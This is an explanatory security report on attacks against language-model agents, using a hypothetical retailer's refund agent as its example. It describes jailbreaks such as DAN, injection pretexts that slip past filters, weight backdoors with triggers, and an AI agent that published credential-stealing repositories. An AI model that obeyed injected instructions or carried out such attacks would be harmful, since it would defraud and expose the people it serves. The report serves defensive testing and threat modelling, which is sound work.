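Safetensors was the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face by April 2026, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). *CryptoTensors* (2025), a paper on encrypting model files, notes that the main programs for running language models, including Transformers and vLLM, support safetensors directly. Estimates of pickle use differ. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, whereas Qin and colleagues found them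 in 9.3% of the popular repositories in their sample. The second figure covers only repositories created in the year to June 2026, so it suggests that newer models have largely moved to other formats, but it doesn't show that older pickle files have disappeared.

Some of the remaining pickle files are spare copies of models that also exist in safetensors. Others belong to libraries such as flair and YOLO, which save complicated objects as well as weights. Kellas and colleagues also found customised language models with a separate pickle file of training settings. PyTorch still relied on pickle in April 2026, when Hugging Face was working with its developers to add safetensors to the core library. The retailer needs only a language model, so it can require safetensors and refuse any pickle file in a repository.

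### Malicious code outside the weights

A safe format protects only the weights, but a model repository usually contains other files. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that copied an OpenAI privacy tool and told users to run an accompanying script. The script installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository reached first place on the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the attackers had almost certainly inflated the download count.

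A malicious repository doesn't need to contain a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the security firm JFrog discovered in November that an AI agent had published credential-stealing repositories on Hugging Face. One of them contained no weights, and the site showed no warning about it. One attack method used a settings file that pointed the loading software to the attacker's scripts, which ran if the user had allowed code from the repository. Hugging Face removed all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

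Refusing code from a model repository does not always stop it from running. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for generating images, video and audio. The library checked for unapproved code at one stage of the download but could pick up unchecked code later. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaws in May 2026. Because the flaws have CVE numbers, an ordinary scanner that compares software versions can find them, but a model-file scanner would not.

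Files in GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers, can be dangerous even if nothing in them runs on loading. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows after the model's weights, where it did nothing on its own. The attacker later altered the chat template, text in the file that the software adds to each prompt, to make the model print a command that unpacks the program. A person or an agent still had to run that command, so the download count does not measure how many machines were infected.

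### Behaviour trained into the weights

A clean scan of a model file does not show that the model behaves well. Someone could train the retailer's model to request a refund whenever an email contains a particular odd phrase, and to act normally otherwise. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The backdoor exists only in the weights, so converting the file to safetensors would not remove it. PickleBall is not designed to protect against such backdoors, which Kellas and colleagues leave to other defences.

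A tester has to run the model or analyse its weights to look for a trigger. Trying suspicious phrases works only if one of them is close to the real trigger. A tester with access to the weights can also search for inputs that change the model's behaviour unusually sharply. No search can cover every possible phrase, so such a scan may expose a backdoor but cannot rule one out. The retailer's $200 limit would still cap each refund that a backdoor triggered.

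## Scanning language models with attack prompts, 2023 to 2026

A prompt scanner, such as the one the retailer would run overnight on its support agent, has to send attacks to the running system and judge the replies, whereas a model-file scanner can work without running the model.

### How garak tests a model

garak, a free scanner that dates from 2023 and that NVIDIA now maintains, shows the usual design. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that maps a network by sending packets to machines and analysing what comes back. garak does the same with text:

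1. A probe supplies attack prompts for one kind of weakness, such as prompt injection or leaking training data.
2. garak sends the prompts to the target, which can be a bare model or a whole application. By default it collects five replies to each prompt, since a model may answer differently each time.
3. An evaluator, which garak calls a detector, decides for each reply whether the attack succeeded.
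4. garak writes a report, with a log of every prompt and reply, a shorter list of the successful attacks, and a summary page of success rates.

A tester can also have garak alter the prompts before it sends them, for example by paraphrasing them or encoding them in a form that a simple text filter would not recognise.

Many of garak's evaluators search for keywords. One well-known jailbreak tells the model to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who has no rules. The evaluator for this attack counts it as successful if the reply contains a phrase such as "successfully jailbroken". Another evaluator checks whether the software packages recommended in a reply exist in a public repository, because an attacker could register a name the model made up and publish malicious code under it. For toxic language, garak uses a classifier.

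To scan the support agent, the retailer might use a probe that sends emails about lost parcels, each with a hidden instruction to write a particular nonsense word. If the word appears in the reply, the agent has obeyed the instruction. To find out whether the agent would also pay out a refund, the retailer would need a test copy of the agent connected to a dummy payment service, and an evaluator that looks for refund requests. Derczynski and colleagues point out that garak does not cover problems in the wider system, such as weak access controls, so it would not detect that the payment service fails to check a refund against a complaint.

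### Fixed prompts, live prompts and conversations

Most of garak's original probes send a fixed list of prompts. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the prompts are unrelated to the target's purpose, and a developer can train a model to refuse well-known ones. Some other scanners, including Giskard (from the company of the same name) and Microsoft's PyRIT, use a second language model to write attacks during the scan. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared Giskard, PyRIT, garak and Meta's CyberSecEval as they stood in late 2024.

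Giskard starts from a description of the target. For some attacks, one model turns the description into a list of requirements, and another writes prompts designed to make the target break them. For the support agent, one requirement might be that it never reveals another customer's address, and several prompts would then try to get one. The generated requirements can be wrong. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the description stated that the assistant worked without any external mechanisms, but Giskard generated a requirement that it include a reporting mechanism for users. Giskard then recorded a failure when the assistant properly refused to help with hacking.

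PyRIT can attack a model over a whole conversation. An attacker model receives a goal, such as obtaining a program that secretly records keystrokes, and writes each new message based on the target's last reply. After each reply, an evaluator model decides whether the attacker has reached the goal and whether to continue. In Brokman and colleagues' tests, PyRIT's conversations succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 9% for its single jailbreak prompts. Conversations also did better against two of the other three models, but worse against Mistral Small. The test set included only 20 conversation attacks, so these results are at most weak evidence that conversations work better than single prompts.

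CyberSecEval mostly tests models that write code. One test gives the model the ten lines before a known piece of insecure code and checks whether the model's completion has the same flaw. The retailer can ignore this test because its agent doesn't write code.

garak has an attacker model of its own. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and by then very old model, on conversations in which people had led a chatbot into toxic replies. It drew toxic replies from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model. A stronger attacker model would presumably do better. But when a model writes new attacks for every scan, a change in the success rate may be due to the attacks and not to the target.

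### The tools in 2026

By December 2026, garak had reached version 0.18.0 and offered more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Earlier that year, according to Cankurt's *Garak*, version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for success rates, and version 0.15.0 added a probe that attacks over several turns and another, the agent breaker, that tests the tools available to an agent. Version 0.17.0, released in September, added labels that sort results by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act, according to *Garak*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake.

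The additions still leave gaps where the retailer is most exposed. Rubinlake describes the agent breaker as garak's only real test for agents, and notes that garak has just a few cases of indirect prompt injection for systems that look up documents. Running every probe can take hours, much of which would go to testing for weaknesses that hardly matter to a retailer, such as a willingness to write malware.

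Promptfoo is another widely used tool. Its developer, founded in 2024, began with an open-source framework for evaluating prompts and model behaviour and later added a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company for an undisclosed price. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents, and promises to continue the open-source project. It says more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo.

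A Frontier customer could then get the model, the platform and the security test from one supplier. This is convenient, and testing during development is better than testing after release, but the supplier has an interest in good results. The same concern applies to garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, because their makers, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, also release models. Open code helps because outsiders can read the prompts and the rules for judging replies.

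### What an attack success rate measures

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the attack success rate (ASR) as:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is one attack prompt and M(xᵢ) is the model's reply to it. E is the evaluator, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the evaluator counts 10 successes in 500 replies, the rate is 2%. The result depends on the evaluator and the choice of prompts as well as on the model. All successes count equally, so a rude reply has the same weight as a false refund.

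Badly chosen prompts can make a harmless model look insecure, so a high attack success rate means little if the prompts don't call for harmful replies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large earlier study of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten prompts about political activities clearly called for a reply that would break OpenAI's policy.

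Evaluator errors distort the rate in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose that 30% of attacks on the support agent really succeed, and that the evaluator catches 80% of the successes but also flags 20% of the failures. Using a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the scan will on average report:

0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, or 38%

A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

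(0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30, or 30%

With this evaluator, an agent that resisted every attack would still show an attack success rate of about 20%. With 100 independent replies, chance alone gives the uncorrected 38% a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either side. The correction divides by 0.60, which widens the margin to about 16 points either side of the corrected 30%.

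The tester also has to measure the evaluator's error rates on the system being tested, by hand-labelling a sample of that system's replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time and an evaluator that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the evaluator makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. In a real case they cite, evaluators often mistook safe replies from one model, Claude 2.1, for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models. According to *Reporting*, part of garak's documentation, the tool's confidence intervals allow for evaluator errors when it has figures for them and otherwise assume a perfect evaluator.

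A scan in which no attack succeeds can also mislead. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that 100 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is still 5% when p is about 3%, so after 100 attempts with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3%. For N attempts the bound is roughly 3/N, so the retailer would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to lower it to 0.1%. If the evaluator misses a fifth of successes, the bound after 100 attempts rises to 3.7%. garak collects five replies per prompt by default, so 100 replies may come from only 20 prompts. Replies to the same prompt are not independent, so a bound that counts them as 100 separate tests can be too low. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the scan.

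A low success rate is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. garak therefore also reports hit@k, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k attempts. If every prompt in a scan succeeds in one of five attempts, hit@1 is 20% but hit@5 is 100%.

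Researchers have sometimes compared success rates from single and repeated attempts as if they were the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but gave the new method 392 attempts at each harmful request and the older method a single attempt. They then sent unaltered harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B, repeating each 50 times on a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different evaluator. Repeated attempts may therefore explain most of the success credited to clever prompting. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* estimates that choices about what to count can shift a reported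 rate by 50 percentage points or more.

### How often evaluators are wrong

Brokman and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu, ran the four scanners against four models with about 5,000 attack prompts and labelled more than a thousand replies by hand. All the scanners made notable errors. In the worst case, garak's evaluators misjudged 37% of attacks. The scanners' reports on jailbreaks of a single model, GPT-4o, also differed enormously:

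| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success on GPT-4o | Margin of error from evaluator mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

The margins of error are too small to explain the gap between garak and PyRIT, so the prompts must account for much of it. A buyer who saw only the garak result would have formed the opposite view of GPT-4o from one who saw only the Giskard result.

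Some of the mistakes were very simple. One garak evaluator searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon. A keyword rule in another scanner treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, when the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. Evaluators that use a language model made subtler errors. One attack asked for a standard answer and an unrestricted one. The model refused in the first but explained how to hide one's tracks online in the second. The evaluator identified the harmful content but recorded the reply as safe, on the grounds that any refusal was enough.

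These tests used versions from 2024. A later study by Erez and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, looked more closely at garak. They ran version 0.13.2 on 25 attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They repeated each scan three times, with the models set to vary their replies as little as possible, and collected 23,000 replies. garak's default evaluators, most of which match text against fixed patterns, judged every reply, and so did Grok-4.1, a language model given general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

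Garak's default evaluators and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the replies in six. Both judged the same replies, so the differences in the reported success rate came entirely from the choice of evaluator. Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in those 22 categories to check which evaluator was right. Measured against GPT-5.2's labels, the default evaluators were 72% accurate and Grok-4.1 was 89% accurate. The 72% figure probably understates garak's accuracy across a whole scan, because it leaves out the three categories where the evaluators largely agreed.

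The averages hide large differences between categories, as this selection shows:

| Attack category | What the attacker wants from the model | Default evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Support for a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | Malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Latent injection | Obedience to an instruction buried in a longer text | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| ANSI escape | Control codes that affect a command window | 89.3% | 89.0% |
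| AV spam scanning | A test string that security filters recognise | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Leak replay | Text from the training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | Forbidden content, using prompts refined by a search | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The simple evaluators beat Grok-4.1 in the last four categories. In most of these, success means that a particular piece of text appears in the reply, which a text search checks well. A keyword search cannot reliably tell whether a reply supports a false claim, because that depends on the reply's meaning.

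Better evaluation was cheap, as using Grok-4.1 for every category added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost $14 to $15. Replacing the few worst evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for 15 cents, and replacing a further group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 evaluators replaced, then fell slightly as Grok-4.1 took over categories that the simple evaluators handled better. Nearly half of the text Grok-4.1 had to read came from latent injection, the category closest to the retailer's problem with emails. The retailer would pay the most in that category, for a gain of two percentage points.

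The main weakness of the study is that its reference labels come from a language model, GPT-5.2. Grok-4.1 may share biases with GPT-5.2 that keyword rules lack, in which case some of its lead reflects agreement between the models rather than accuracy. Erez and colleagues found 93% agreement between GPT-5.2 and a person on 200 labels, but the person was the first author. ANSI escape was one of the categories where GPT-5.2 made the most errors, so the 0.3-point difference there is not meaningful. These problems do not explain the default evaluators' results in the misleading-claims category, where they were almost always wrong.

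garak's developers now test their evaluators too. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that they use labelled replies to measure precision, the share of reported successes that are real, and recall, the share of real successes that the evaluator reports. They combine the two in an F1 score, equal to 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and rank evaluators by it. Models supplied some of these labels as well, and some evaluators have no score yet. F1 also gives equal weight to both measures, whereas the retailer may prefer to read through some false alarms if it means missing fewer ways to extract a refund.

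### Fixed prompts against attackers who adapt

Even a perfect evaluator can judge only the attacks in the scan. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using prompts designed to beat each defence. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

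The attack programs repeatedly proposed prompts, scored how well they worked, and used the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising prompts, and in another, the attacker was a model trained with rewards for successful attacks. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in an online competition.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences change only the text given to the model. One marks the trusted parts, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted parts. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Three of the four filters that screen text for attacks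 let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so evaluator errors do not explain the results.

Many of the winning prompts looked like ordinary office business. One claimed that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. An email to the retailer could similarly claim that the tracking firm can't start a search until the customer has received a refund. A filter looking for phrases like "ignore your instructions" would miss that claim.

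Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker generous conditions. The programs had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster writing to the support agent would see only its replies. But the people in the competition also had limited feedback, and they collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search program broke 69%. Less feedback would slow down a determined attacker without offering much protection. Nasr and colleagues accept that the filters still have some use because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

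A low attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts is therefore poor evidence that a system is secure. Fixed prompts can still serve as a regression test, which checks whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work. idvorkin's *Garak*, a page of personal notes, recommends running the same probes on every new release of a model and comparing the scores. If the prompts, evaluator and settings stay the same, a different result must come from the changed system or from chance. When a scanner writes new attacks each time, it is harder to tell whether the system caused the difference, because the attacks have changed too.

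A difference between scans can still be due to chance. Suppose the support agent fails 10 of 500 independent attempts before an update and 20 of 500 afterwards. Two scans of an unchanged agent would differ by at least 10 failures about 6% of the time. The retailer should rerun the scan before attributing the increase to the update. It should read the new failures either way, because the agent might have issued a refund in one of them.

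The test also becomes less useful with age. Derczynski and colleagues warn that developers gradually learn to handle the examples in any fixed set, so scores improve while the set becomes less representative of real attacks. They consider it pointless to use garak as a benchmark. Rubinlake, drawing on garak's own FAQ, advises against comparing scores from different versions or relying on pass rates more than six months old. For regression testing, the retailer should use the same version of garak within each comparison, and run the old and new versions side by side when it upgrades. It should also add its own attacks to the nightly scan, such as a delivery note that a red team has used to get an instruction past the agent. The model's developer cannot have trained on that note if the retailer keeps it private.

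### Prompt-injection rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and the results of its safety tests. Some cards now show how prompt-injection success grows with the number of attempts, which is more useful than a single rate. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus models and two competitors, Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

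| Model | Test | Success in 1 attempt | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test of indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5 | Same test as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Muse Spark | Same test as Opus 4.8 | not given | 16.5% in 15 |
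| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same test as Opus 4.8 | not given | 20.0% in 15 |

Repeated attack attempts are not independent. If they were, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would give about 38% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100, but Opus 4.5's rates were lower, especially the 63% at 100. This is probably because some attack goals are easy to reach and others are nearly impossible, so mostly the hard ones remain after the first few attempts. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent therefore overstates the risk from many attempts, though 63% is still high.

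The setting matters as much as persistence. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, whose system card dates from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, added safeguards only reduced the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The retailer's agent, which reads email and requests refunds, matches neither setting, so neither figure necessarily applies to it.

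Opus 5, from July 2026, did far better. Besides the results in the table, its card reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios in which the model operates a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That headline overstates the result, because by the 3/N rule, zero in 129 is consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, even if the evaluator is perfect and the scenarios are independent. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% on Gray Swan's test is still a large improvement between two models from one developer.

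Comparisons between developers' own figures are much less reliable. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, meaning successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in browsers before its safeguards were applied. VentureBeat explains that OpenAI used known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour in 129 browser environments. Anthropic's much higher figure partly reflects this harder test, and a developer that tests less strictly will report better results.

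OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 rank the GPT-5.6 models differently. OpenAI attacked its three models with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful prompt injections. In an August 2026 update, direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol was thus the weakest of the three against indirect injection in OpenAI's tests, but it was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models in Anthropic's card. A retailer choosing between Sol and Luna would favour Luna based on OpenAI's results and Sol based on Anthropic's card, and would do better to run both models in a test copy of its own agent.

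## Threat modelling adapted to models and agents, 2020 to 2026

Even an accurate injection rate does not measure how much harm a successful injection would do to the retailer. That depends on what the support agent can read and do, which the threat model should describe. The retailer could still diagram the system and ask STRIDE's six questions about each part. But STRIDE assumes that software keeps instructions apart from data and behaves the same way each time, and a language model does neither.

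An arrow on a STRIDE diagram usually represents data, and the receiving program decides what to do with it. However, according to Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a model may treat any text it receives as an instruction. The arrow from the policy store to the model can therefore also carry commands for the payment service. Web programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. They solved it by sending the commands and the customer's data to the database separately. Prompt injection has no such remedy because, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, it exploits the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, which makes language models useful.

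Behaviour also varies between runs, so an analyst has to consider rare outcomes as well as typical ones. Microsoft warns against dismissing a severe failure as unlikely, since something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. If the retailer gets 1,000 emails a day, it would see a one-in-a-million failure by accident about once every three years, but an attacker who finds a rare wording that causes the failure will send it again.

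When a model can use tools, a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a purchasing agent with broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its authority for them. The attack is hard to detect because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do.

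### MITRE ATLAS

Few people who write threat models have attacked a language model, so they need a record of what attackers have tried. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. It groups attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage (such as stealing data), and by technique, the method used to achieve it. It also lists mitigations and case studies.

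The MITRE ATLAS catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and has grown quickly since agents became common. The counts below come from MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021) and *Updates* (2025), and from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
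| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The security firm Zenity helped MITRE write the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents in autumn 2025. Several entries from October 2025 describe attacks that were already in ATT&CK, such as copying passwords out of an operating system's memory. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report a change to monthly releases and a further expansion with the help of 16 companies.

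One entry from version 2026.07, in MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), reads in outline:

- **Name and number:** Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0086
- **Applies to:** agentic AI
- **Maturity:** Realized
- **Dates:** created 30 September 2025, modified 27 May 2026
- **Method:** the attacker gets an agent to put sensitive data into the input of a tool that can send or write, such as email, so that the theft looks like a normal action
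- **Variants:** the attacker directs a legitimate tool through prompt injection (AML.T0051) or supplies a malicious tool (AML.T0110)

The retailer's agent sends the tracking firm a query for every lost parcel. An easily missed risk under this entry is that an attacker might get the agent to add another customer's address to that query.

The maturity rating shows how much evidence exists for a technique. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that it works, "Demonstrated" means testers have used it on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE rates a malicious update to a popular AI component as Realized, but hidden prompts that arrive by email or support ticket only as Demonstrated. These ratings don't measure how likely each attack is against the retailer. The malicious update has the higher rating even though very few people can slip one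 into the retailer's software, while anyone can send the retailer an email.

ATLAS can also help defenders find steps that several attacks share. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research group at MITRE, matched attack patterns involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the steps on which attackers rely. A defence at such a step can block many attacks at once. In the retailer's system, the refund request is a chokepoint because every attempt to steal money has to go through it.

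### OWASP's lists and the seven layers of MAESTRO

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of the ten main risks to web applications, now publishes similar lists for language-model applications and for agents. These lists are much shorter than ATLAS, so they are easier to start with. The list for language models includes prompt injection and excessive agency (giving a model more power than its job requires).

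The ten categories for agents overlap heavily. OWASP links prompt injection to six of them, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. A team could deal with the other four without doing anything about prompt injection, so the number of categories covered is a poor measure of progress.

OWASP's 2025 survey of agent security mostly described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition links nearly every category to CVE entries, vendor warnings or breach reports. Much of this evidence concerns coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks. The workflow tool n8n has the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Anthropic's Claude Code with 22. These counts depend partly on how hard people look for flaws, and they give little idea of how often anyone attacks a support agent.

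ATLAS and the OWASP lists cover what can go wrong, but a team also has to describe the system it is defending. MAESTRO, a framework for modelling threats to agents, divides the system into seven layers. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied them to an agent that monitors a computer network. For the support agent, they might look like this:

| Layer | In the retailer's system |
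|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The downloaded language model |
| 2. Data operations | Policy documents and order records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The open-source framework that carries out tool calls |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the agent |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The overnight prompt scan and the refund log |
| 6. Security and compliance | Keys, passwords and access rules |
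| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, staff and the tracking firm's tool server |

The layers are most useful as reminders of parts that diagrams tend to omit. Someone who draws the path of a refund may well leave out the log, and so never ask whether an attacker could alter it.

Zambare and colleagues tested two attacks on their own agent. One replayed network traffic to overload it, and the other tampered with the log file that served as its memory. Both delayed the agent's updates and increased its computing load. STRIDE's denial of service and tampering categories would have covered both attacks, although Zambare and colleagues argue that STRIDE is inadequate for agents. They also use the seven layers inconsistently, since their table of threats assigns problems to "Memory", "Planning" and "Perception", which are not among them.

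### Microsoft's 2026 guidance

Microsoft starts with what the owner wants to protect, including intangibles such as customers' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. The team then maps how the real system assembles the model's input, including every outside source of text, and lists actions the system must never take. For example, the retailer might allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Like the $200 limit, this rule belongs in the payment service's code.

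Traditional risk management ranks risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft proposes ranking them by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the type of response. A frequent failure, such as small false refunds, needs an automatic control such as a limit, whereas a rare but severe one, such as theft of the whole customer database, may need a member of staff on call. Ranking by impact alone has a drawback for a business with a small security team, because almost any system has some conceivable disaster that could take up all the team's time.

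The guidance also covers failures that involve no attacker. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from the security consultancy Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside services in under an hour. A spending cap would have limited the loss, and would work equally well against a loop started by an attacker.

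Kohnfelder and Garg never expected teams to fix everything, so Microsoft is unfair to its own earlier work when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes a team can remove every risk. The newer guidance puts more emphasis on limiting the damage when the model misbehaves. A shorter companion page, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, usefully judges success by whether the owner learns of misuse mainly from its logs or from users' complaints. It also notes the drawbacks of the extra controls, including slower responses and more work for reviewers.

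### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team without time for a full threat model can start with a rule of thumb. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data from such an agent with a single injected prompt that directs it to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this kind of theft.

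Meta turned the idea into a limit, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent may work alone if it has at most two of the three properties, but needs a person in the loop if it has all three.

The support agent has all three properties, since it can look up orders, read strangers' emails and write to customers. It has to read emails to do its job, so the retailer must restrict one of the other two. The retailer could write code that lets the agent look up only the sender's own orders and reply only to the address on file. A thief who forged another customer's address would never see the reply. Queries to the tracking firm could contain only a tracking number. An email with injected instructions would still reach the agent, but the attacker could extract little beyond their own data.

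Willison's rule is about data theft, so it misses other losses. An agent that issues refunds but has no access to private data would pass the test and could still pay a fraudster. Meta's wording is broader because it covers access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and making changes as well as communicating. A payment service would qualify on both counts. Human approval can also fail, because a clerk who approves hundreds of ordinary refunds a day may stop reading them.

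### Twelve threats to the support agent

For a full threat model, the retailer goes through the trust boundaries one at a time and asks who could send something harmful across each. Suppose it already has the $200 limit in the payment service's code, scans the agent nightly with stock injections, accepts model files only in safetensors format, and checks its software versions against the CVE list weekly. It has not yet added the restrictions described above.

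| No. | Trust boundary | Attacker | Route | Effect | Existing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inbox to model | Dishonest customer | Email with a hidden instruction or invented policy | Repeated refunds for parcels that arrived | $200 limit; nightly prompt scan |
| 2 | Model to outgoing mail | Stalker or identity thief | Email that persuades the agent to discuss someone else's order | Leak of a name and address | Standing instructions only |
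| 3 | Inbox to model | Vandal | Flood of long emails that cause repeated tool calls | Large computing bill, slow service | Spam filter |
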